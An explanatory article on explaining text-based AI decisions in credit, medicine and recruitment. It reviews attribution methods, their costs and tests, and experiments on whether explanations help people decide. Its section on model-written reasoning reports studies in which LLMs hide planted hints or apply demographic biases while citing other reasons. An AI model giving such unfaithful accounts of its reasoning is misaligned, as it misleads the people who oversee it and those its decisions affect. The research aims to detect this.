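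The researchers then compared six methods, including SHAP, LIME and four gradient methods, on a model that sorts news sentences by topic. They took the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average sentence. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words had the same rank in both lists. This measure is strict because one extra word at the top moves all the others down a place. But even two closely related gradient methods shared only 61% of their top words in any order. The methods disagreed more on text than on tables, perhaps because a text has more features to rank. The model was an older type, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

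Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners how they resolve such disagreements. In 86% of the responses, people either applied an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. A lender in that position could choose whichever method gives the least embarrassing reason. Its validator should therefore fix the method, its settings and the categories of spending before release.

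### Testing an attribution against the model

Disagreement alone doesn't reveal which explanation is unfaithful. To find out, researchers extend the home insurer's deletion test. They run the model without the passages *E* that an explanation ranks highest, and then on those passages alone:

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *E*)

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*E* alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high because removing *E* should take away what the model relied on, and sufficiency should be low because *E* alone should nearly reproduce the score. If *E* consists of "late notice" and "water damage", comprehensiveness is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. Sufficiency is 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10, which is negative because *E* omits the receipt, which had lowered the score.

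Attribution does reasonably well on these tests. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports results for small models, including one that predicts from clinical text whether a case is an emergency. LIME and two versions of SHAP beat both a random ranking and the removal of one feature at a time. On the emergency cases, LIME had the best comprehensiveness, but a version of SHAP had the best sufficiency. Several people interviewed by Dhaini and colleagues complained that there are no agreed tests. Without them, a vendor can truthfully call its method the most faithful by choosing a measure on which it scores best.

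The tests are also flawed because deleting words leaves a text that nobody would write, and the model's output may change in response to the odd wording rather than the missing information. "Soft" versions of the two measures try to avoid this by weakening each word's vector in proportion to its importance.

A good average can also hide worse explanations for some people. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan et al., 2025) applied six attribution methods to five small language models and compared how faithful, simple and stable the explanations were for texts about men and texts about women. Many of the texts came in pairs that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". Explanation quality differed significantly by gender in 72.4% of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and training run, and the difference was more than trivial in 54.8%. It persisted in models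 trained from scratch on balanced data.

Some of these tasks required the model to identify gender, so gendered words were bound to matter, and the gaps were generally smaller in a task where gender mattered less. The study doesn't measure the gap in a hospital's own system, but it is a good reason to run the deletion test separately for each group. Otherwise, explanations might help doctors catch the software's mistakes about women but not the same mistakes about men.

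Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees said that explanations are also harder to get right in languages other than English, and they blamed a shortage of large, good datasets. Languages differ, too, in how much meaning one word can hold. A German claims file may contain "Leitungswasserschaden", which means damage from a water pipe. An explanation tool that deletes whole words can't separate the pipe from the damage, and deleting parts of words may leave a meaningless fragment.

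### What attribution costs with a large language model

*llmSHAP* (2025) explains that exact Shapley values require a score for every combination of phrases, which means 2*ⁿ* runs of the model for *n* phrases. Three phrases take eight runs, but 30 take more than a billion. In practice, SHAP uses a sample of the combinations. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) sampled 200 combinations for each of 285 questions, which took 57,000 calls to each LLM.

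Making 200 model calls per explanation is affordable for a one-off study or an overnight search for faults. But a claims handler who should see the reason within two seconds can't wait for 200 calls to run one after another. Running them in parallel reduces the delay but not the cost, and an insurer with 1,000 claims a day would pay for 200,000 extra calls daily. Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees named cost and delay as obstacles, and some considered their usual methods infeasible for LLMs.

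Several shortcuts reduce the computation these explanations require. *llmSHAP* includes a version that varies only a few neighbouring phrases at a time, which keeps the computation manageable as texts get longer, but it never removes distant phrases together. If a file mentions a lawsuit on page one and again on page nine, deleting either mention alone may change nothing, and both will look unimportant. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) looks for phrases that matter in combination and needs a tenth as many calls as an earlier method. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a second model that learns to predict the Shapley values directly. This is fast, but the explanation is then itself a prediction that somebody has to check. The simplest shortcut is to treat whole sentences as the units, which also makes the explanation readable.

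An LLM that writes free text doesn't produce a score to divide among its inputs. The analyst can instead use the probability of a particular word, such as "reject", as do several methods described in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026). If the vendor doesn't disclose probabilities, she has to run each version several times and count the rejections, which multiplies the number of runs again.

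### Reasons that the model writes itself

Practitioners may instead use a rationale generated by an LLM, since it is easy to generate and reads well. To test whether such rationales are faithful, researchers often ask an LLM a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the LLM switches to that answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful rationale should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a 2025 experiment of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

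Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Using 498 questions and six types of hint, he obtained 10,276 switched answers. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. With a different automatic judge, the overall figure was 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice its earlier result, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. These percentages depend heavily on the test, so a deployer can't assume that any of them applies to its own system.

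Models acknowledged the hint in 79.4% of cases when it was a supposed leak of the answer key, but in only 53.9% when it was an expert's opinion and 35.5% when it was their own supposed previous answer. Real files often contain opinions and previous decisions. An adjuster may have written "looks like fraud to me" in a claim file, or a doctor may have copied an old diagnosis into a clinical note. An LLM could adopt either conclusion and cite only other facts to justify it.

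Users may also see less than the researchers did if they are shown only the final answer. In Young's study, a rough keyword count found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports the same pattern in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, where the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not. If the vendor supplies the reasoning, a bank or hospital should store it with the final answer, because the reasoning is the more faithful record.

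Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also documents unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts. The most relevant evidence for lenders is in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), for which Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues had seven LLMs approve or reject up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications. The applications came in pairs that differed in a single respect. They looked for differences that shifted the decisions significantly but that the LLM cited in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision flipped.

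Five of the seven LLMs favoured women in this way, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Three favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, by up to 4.8 points, and two favoured a formal tone, by up to 4.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often than others. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as acceptable in the other, and mentioned religion in neither. A lender that copied this reasoning into a notice would give the debt ratio as the principal reason, although the other application was approved with the same ratio.

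These effects are small, and some of the altered applications may have differed in more than one way. But the resume-screening experiment also found a bias that the written reasoning didn't reveal. Only a text model would pick up tone, because a table of income and debt doesn't have one.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (*Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, 2026) asked six LLMs 150 medical exam questions and had them name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then removed the named concepts from the question one at a time. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer: 21% when the original answer was correct and 40% when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues take this as a sign that the models often reach the right answer by a shortcut and justify it afterwards.

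The LLMs may have done badly on this test because the cases contained plenty of evidence, rather than because the models relied on a shortcut. A patient with a typical illness has several signs of it, and the diagnosis often stands if any one of them is removed, so a good doctor might do badly too. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would have to remove concepts in groups, as SHAP does. When they asked the same question ten times, the LLMs mostly repeated their answers but named largely different concepts each time. This finding is harder to dismiss, although some of these may have been the same concept in other words. A doctor who reads only one of the ten versions would not know how arbitrary the selection was.

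Training can make a model's explanations of its own answers more faithful. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted words into questions and rewarded two small LLMs for mentioning the insertion if and only if it had changed their answer. The correlation between an insertion's influence and its mention rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. But training on random words helped little or not at all when the influence was the user's stated opinion. Nobody could train a model in advance on every influence that a claim file might contain.

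Researchers don't agree on how to test these rationales either. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests don't suit such rationales, partly because asking an LLM to explain a decision can change that decision. A hospital should at least test the system with explanations switched on, as its doctors will use it.

### Sources and internals

Links to source passages avoid much of this difficulty when a document contains the answer, but they can't explain a judgement such as a match score. The linked passage may also have had little or no influence on the LLM's output, so a link can support a statement without showing what caused the LLM to produce it.

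Work on models' internals might one day reveal the cause directly, but deployers can't yet do much with it. Mohammadi and colleagues cite critiques that the features researchers extract don't reliably detect the concepts they seem to represent, and comparisons in which steering a model with these features worked less well than prompting it. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares the SHAP values of 116 internal features with what happened when researchers altered those features. The values correlated only modestly with the size of the effect (0.26 to 0.28) and didn't reliably indicate its direction. A lender would need to know whether a factor helped or hurt the applicant before listing it.

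*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, found no clinical studies that traced how a model's internal representations led to its answers. The most usable result so far is probably from resume screening, where researchers neutralised the internal directions for race and gender. This makes the decisions fairer but doesn't explain them, and an employer can do it only with a model whose internal numbers it can change.

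### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that an explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. People who rely on the explanation can't tell which cases it gets wrong. She therefore recommended models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or scorecards. She also disputed that such models must be less accurate, because simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data has meaningful features.

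Text doesn't come with meaningful features, so her second argument is weaker here. Many of Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees had seen performance drop with models that were explainable by design, and considered this most serious in fields such as medicine, which need both performance and explainability. They gave no measurements, and the loss surely varies by task. A word-counting model may be good enough to sort short insurance claims into hail and burst pipes, but it will struggle to tell whether a medical note is describing heart failure in the patient or in her mother.

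Complex models can also be inaccurate. In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) trained eight language models to rate teachers' feedback from classroom transcripts on a scale of 1 to 7. The best was off by 0.96 points on average, the same error as giving every transcript the same middling score. All nine LLMs they prompted did worse. SHAP identified the sentences behind the trained models' ratings better than an LLM's own selection did, but even a faithful explanation is of little use when the model has learned so little.

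A team should therefore build a readable model first and require any black-box model to outperform it. Without that comparison, the team is only assuming that it needs the black box for accuracy. If a word-counting model misclassifies 6% of claims and an LLM misclassifies 5%, the validator can judge whether classifying one more claim in a hundred correctly justifies the LLM's extra cost and opacity. For a hospital, it may well.

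The design suggested for credit notices, in which a text model extracts named fields for a scorecard, combines the two. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a related design, in which the LLM translates a problem into formal terms and an ordinary program works out the answer. Only the program's step is faithful by construction.

### Which method for which use

The table includes the test that earlier examples relied on, which is to change the text and run the model again.

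| Method | Finance | Medicine | Resume matching | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP and LIME | Searching old claims for words that shouldn't matter | Finding out why a coding model keeps making the same error | Finding proxies such as a college or graduation year | Wording a notice; instant explanations of an LLM |
| Gradient methods | Quick checks of a classifier the bank runs itself | Quick checks of a hospital's own coding model | A vendor's checks of its own matching model | Closed LLMs |
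| Changing the text and rerunning | Confirming the reason in a credit notice | Checking whether a suggestion depended on a symptom | Checking whether a name or career gap changed the score | Influences that nobody thought to test |
| Generated rationales | Hypotheses for a fraud investigator | Suggestions a doctor can check against the record | Notes a recruiter can check against the resume | Credit notices; proof that a system doesn't discriminate |
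| Links to sources | Auditing extracted fields | Billing codes and summaries | Evidence of a skill or licence | Omissions; overall scores |
| Work on internals | Research | Research | Reducing bias in an open model | Explaining a decision to anyone affected |
| Readable model on named fields | Credit decisions and their notices | Choosing treatment options from a guideline | Applying the job's stated criteria | Errors in the extracted fields; judgements that depend on context |

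A lender that rents a closed LLM and lets it decide applications directly is in the worst position. The lender can test any reason it suspects by changing the application and running it again, but it can't be sure it has thought of the principal reasons, which Regulation B still requires it to state in the notice.

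## Whether explanations improve decisions

Much of the demand for explanations rests on the assumption that people make better decisions when they see the reason for a recommendation. The FDA's criterion on independent review and the AI Act's rules on human oversight both depend on this assumption. Researchers have tested it in dozens of experiments, and it holds less often than one would expect.

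### Trust, acceptance, accuracy and caught mistakes

An explanation can affect how much people say they trust a system, how often they accept its advice, how often the final decision is right, and how many of the system's mistakes they catch. Studies often measure one of these and draw conclusions about another. For a yes-or-no decision, a simple formula connects the last three:

joint accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *c*

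Here *p* is the share of cases in which the advice is right, *a* is the share of right advice that people accept, and *c* is the share of wrong advice that they catch. Suppose claims handlers behave as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice caught | Joint accuracy if the model is right 80% of the time | Joint accuracy if it is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
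| Without explanations | 85% | 60% | 80% | 72.5% |
| With explanations | 95% | 30% | 82% | 62.5% |

With the better model, explanations raise accuracy by two points, but the handlers catch only 6 of the model's 20 mistakes per 100 claims, down from 12. Catching mistakes is the main reason to employ them. With the weaker model, the same change in behaviour lowers accuracy by ten points. Joint accuracy measured with one model is therefore weak evidence of how the explanations would work with another.

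*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports an improvement in accuracy, but all the advice in the experiment was correct, so anyone who followed it more often also became more accurate. *Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023) found that LLM explanations made three doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although between 5% and 30% of the LLM's outputs contained potential errors.

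### Experiments with text

In many early experiments, the AI was much better at the task than the participants. For example, people who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with an AI that gave explanations. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so the participants would have done better to accept all its answers.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, who either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). Some saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the most influential words, which were found with LIME or picked by a person. For the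 LSAT, it was a short argument written by a person.

On beer reviews, unaided participants were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Participants who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score reached 89%, and those who also saw LIME's highlights for the recommended answer reached 88%. Adding explanations to the confidence score did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks (beer reviews, book reviews and LSAT questions). On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, it made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people found those mistakes obvious.

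LLMs write more fluent explanations, but fluency may not improve decisions. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, showed 320 online participants short profiles of people, along with GPT-4o's prediction of whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Participants who also got a neutrally worded explanation followed the prediction more often than those who saw the prediction alone, but they were no more accurate. Many of the additional predictions they followed were wrong. The profiles were tables, so the finding is about prose explanations, not decisions about text.

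*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result. The experiment gave 80 people LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, selected so that 60% were right. People who saw only the answer scored 48.5%, and those who also saw the LLM's explanation scored 72.5%. By the formula above, 16 of the 24 extra points came from accepting more of the right answers (89.2% instead of 62.5%), and the other 8 came from correcting more of the wrong ones (47.5% instead of 27.5%).

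The explanations helped people catch the LLM's mistakes, which is rare in this literature. A likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check each step of the argument against the text. But each group had only 20 people, and even with explanations they missed more than half of the mistakes.

### Doctors, recruiters and lenders

Professionals know more than crowd workers and have more at stake, so they might make better use of explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without help. The other radiologists saw GPT-4's diagnosis, its list of the five most likely diagnoses, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.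 Those who saw the reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis, though the confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 14.2.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from reading the reasoning, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its answers more accurate (80% instead of 75%). The reasoning still helped in an analysis that adjusted for this, but it had no significant effect on cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format. It also didn't clearly help radiologists catch mistakes. They followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with the reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time without it. Radiologists who saw the list of five did much worse, adopting a wrong top suggestion 63% to 80% of the time, perhaps because a list of alternatives looks complete.

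Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations as a protection against a faulty model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with respiratory failure, and a random half saw explanations with the AI's ratings. Some of the ratings came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in percentage points:

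| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The explanations were heatmaps on chest X-rays, so the result applies only partly to text. A heatmap shows which regions influenced the model's output but not what in those regions mattered, whereas a doctor can at least read a highlighted sentence.

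Textual explanations don't necessarily improve decisions. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians worked from real admission records. When the LLM gave a biased answer, the physicians' own answers often failed to improve or got worse, and showing them the LLM's reasoning afterwards did not reverse the effect.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes another imaging experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Accuracy was 88.5% when explanations were added, but this further gain was not significant. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced readers' accuracy fell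 from 82.3% to 45.5%. The radiologists saw no explanations, but the drop shows roughly how large an effect an explanation would have to counteract.

In recruitment, there is better evidence about trust than about decisions. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, showed 410 HR managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked applicants, first without explanations and then with one of three kinds. The managers did not have to choose whom to hire. They rated the explained versions as more trustworthy and helpful, but mostly did no better on five factual questions about what the dashboard showed. Managers who knew little about AI did worse with "what if?" explanations, answering 2.36 questions correctly on average instead of 2.93. Those who knew most about AI improved a lot when they saw the important features, from 1.98 to 3.35, but their initial score was unusually low.

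The evidence on loan officers is weaker still. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) uses loan approval as its test case partly because most laypeople are familiar with it. In an older experiment on loan defaults that Bansal and colleagues cite, people with explanations closed about two-thirds of the gap between unaided people and the model. Loan officers have experience and can phone the applicant, so their results could be better or worse.

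### When checking the reason is cheaper than redoing the task

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) accounts for these mixed results by arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. The paper uses a maze as an example. If an AI says only that the maze has a way out, the person has to trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, anyone can check in seconds whether it crosses a wall. This check doesn't depend on how the AI found the path, so an explanation can help people verify an answer without being faithful to the AI's reasoning.

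Fok and Weld apply this idea to 29 experiments. In five, the explanation let people check the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three the recommendation and a confidence score worked just as well without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking. One of the five also seems to be a trivia game that Bansal and colleagues had counted among the experiments in which the AI did better alone.

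The theory makes sense in terms of cost. Checking a recommendation is worthwhile if

*k* < *q* × *d* × *L*

where *k* is the cost of the check, *q* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *d* is the share of mistakes that the check reveals, and *L* is the loss from accepting a wrong one. Suppose 5% of an insurer's flags are wrong and each wrong rejection costs it €300. Rereading the whole file would reveal every mistake, so it is worth 0.05 × €300 = €15 per claim. But it takes a handler half an hour, which costs €20. Comparing a quoted policy exclusion with a quoted passage from the claim takes two minutes and costs €1.33. Even if this reveals only half of the mistakes, it is worth €7.50.

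Practitioners can check billing codes, licences on a resume and fields extracted from a bank statement against the source text, but they generally can't check predictions this way. No passage in a bank statement can show a loan officer whether the applicant will repay, even if the system highlights the words behind its prediction. Negative findings, like omissions from a summary, also take a lot of work to check, because a recruiter has to read the whole resume to confirm that it doesn't mention payroll taxes.

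People may not check a system's advice even when checking is easy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which explanations with links to evidence reduced over-reliance on LLMs, although few people opened the sources. Raising the stakes may help, since according to *Is That Clear?* (2026), people rely less on wrong advice when checking it is more worthwhile. Making people think before they accept advice also reduces over-reliance, but they tend to like such systems less. A vendor that judges its product by user satisfaction may therefore remove the feature that helps users catch the most mistakes.

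A passage that looks relevant can also mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered text questions, then saw an LLM's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. Everyone saw the sources along with the answer, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

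The physicians also judged whether each source supported the LLM's answer. When they were initially right and the LLM was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the LLM, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly assign convincing sources, and a physician who was already wavering may have judged the sources more generously. Still, sources could plausibly mislead physicians, because a textbook passage can be accurate and about the right disease without settling what this patient has. The doctor who saw "dry cough" next to "lisinopril" had the same problem until she compared the dates.

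### The case for relying on tested performance

If explanations so often fail to improve decisions, a hospital might do better to spend the money on testing whether the software works. Medicine already judges drugs by whether they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still not certain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was wrong, after many women had undergone a more damaging operation than they needed.

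Insisting on a readable model can also harm patients if that model is less accurate than a black box. Suppose a black box misses 8% of cancers and a readable model misses 10%. Among 5,000 people with cancer, the readable model would miss 100 more.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) conclude that explainability should not be a requirement for clinical AI. They think current methods are unlikely to provide the trust, transparency and protection from bias that people expect from them in decisions about individual patients. They instead recommend rigorous validation on data like the developer's own and on data from elsewhere.

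Some researchers also worry that explanations give false reassurance. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding", meaning that people believe they understand a black box better when they don't. Some of the experiments support this. When Cohen and colleagues gave 27 people visual puzzles, seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but made people more confident. The HR managers also rated dashboards with explanations more highly, though they didn't understand them any better.

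Employers can test performance too. *Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments in which finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from resumes. An employer could act on this result without knowing how the AI assessed the candidates, though someone who passes an interview may not do the job well.

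The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a vendor can replace the LLM behind a product after it has been tested, whereas aspirin stays the same. A doctor who prescribes lithium can also watch how the patient responds and stop, but an employer never finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed. The test also has to include the people who will use the system. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so a hospital that tested only the LLM would have overestimated how accurate radiologists would be when using it.

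### What tested performance leaves open

Defenders of explanations point out that a doctor can't tell from a model's average accuracy whether it is right about a particular patient. A model that is right 95% of the time is still wrong about one patient in 20. Explanations help with this only if they let the doctor recognize the errors. The evidence supports this kind of benefit when people can check the reason against something, as on the LSAT. It mostly doesn't for heatmaps, highlighted words or persuasive prose, and a confidence score may work as well as those.

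Another reply is that refused applicants need reasons they can contest, and good test results don't provide them. The experiments neither support nor refute this, because the reasons went to the person making the decision rather than the person affected by it. The argument rests on law and common sense, as in the case of the applicant whose driving school the model mistook for a payday lender. To estimate how many applicants would spot such a mistake, a lender could give volunteers refusal notices based on their own records, with one error planted in each, and count how many errors they find.

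The third reply, that developers need explanations to find faults, has good support from practice, though not from these experiments. Engineers were the main users of explanations in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews, and Fok and Weld exclude debugging from their criticism. In a well-known example, a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Its predictions were accurate because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, so testing its accuracy on old records would not have revealed a problem. But a hospital that used the network to decide who needed intensive care could have sent these patients home. Rich Caruana and colleagues therefore preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and change the weight given to asthma.

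Supporters of testing can point out that the network correctly predicted deaths under normal care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different decision without testing it for that. But somebody has to notice that the two decisions differ, and seeing asthma listed as a protective factor is a quick way to do so.

But explanations don't reveal every fault. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* warns that the same features may contribute most to both correct and incorrect predictions. If "heart failure" is the top phrase whenever a coding model assigns I11.0, whether the code is right or wrong, the developer learns little from the ranking and has to read the notes to find out what the wrong cases have in common.
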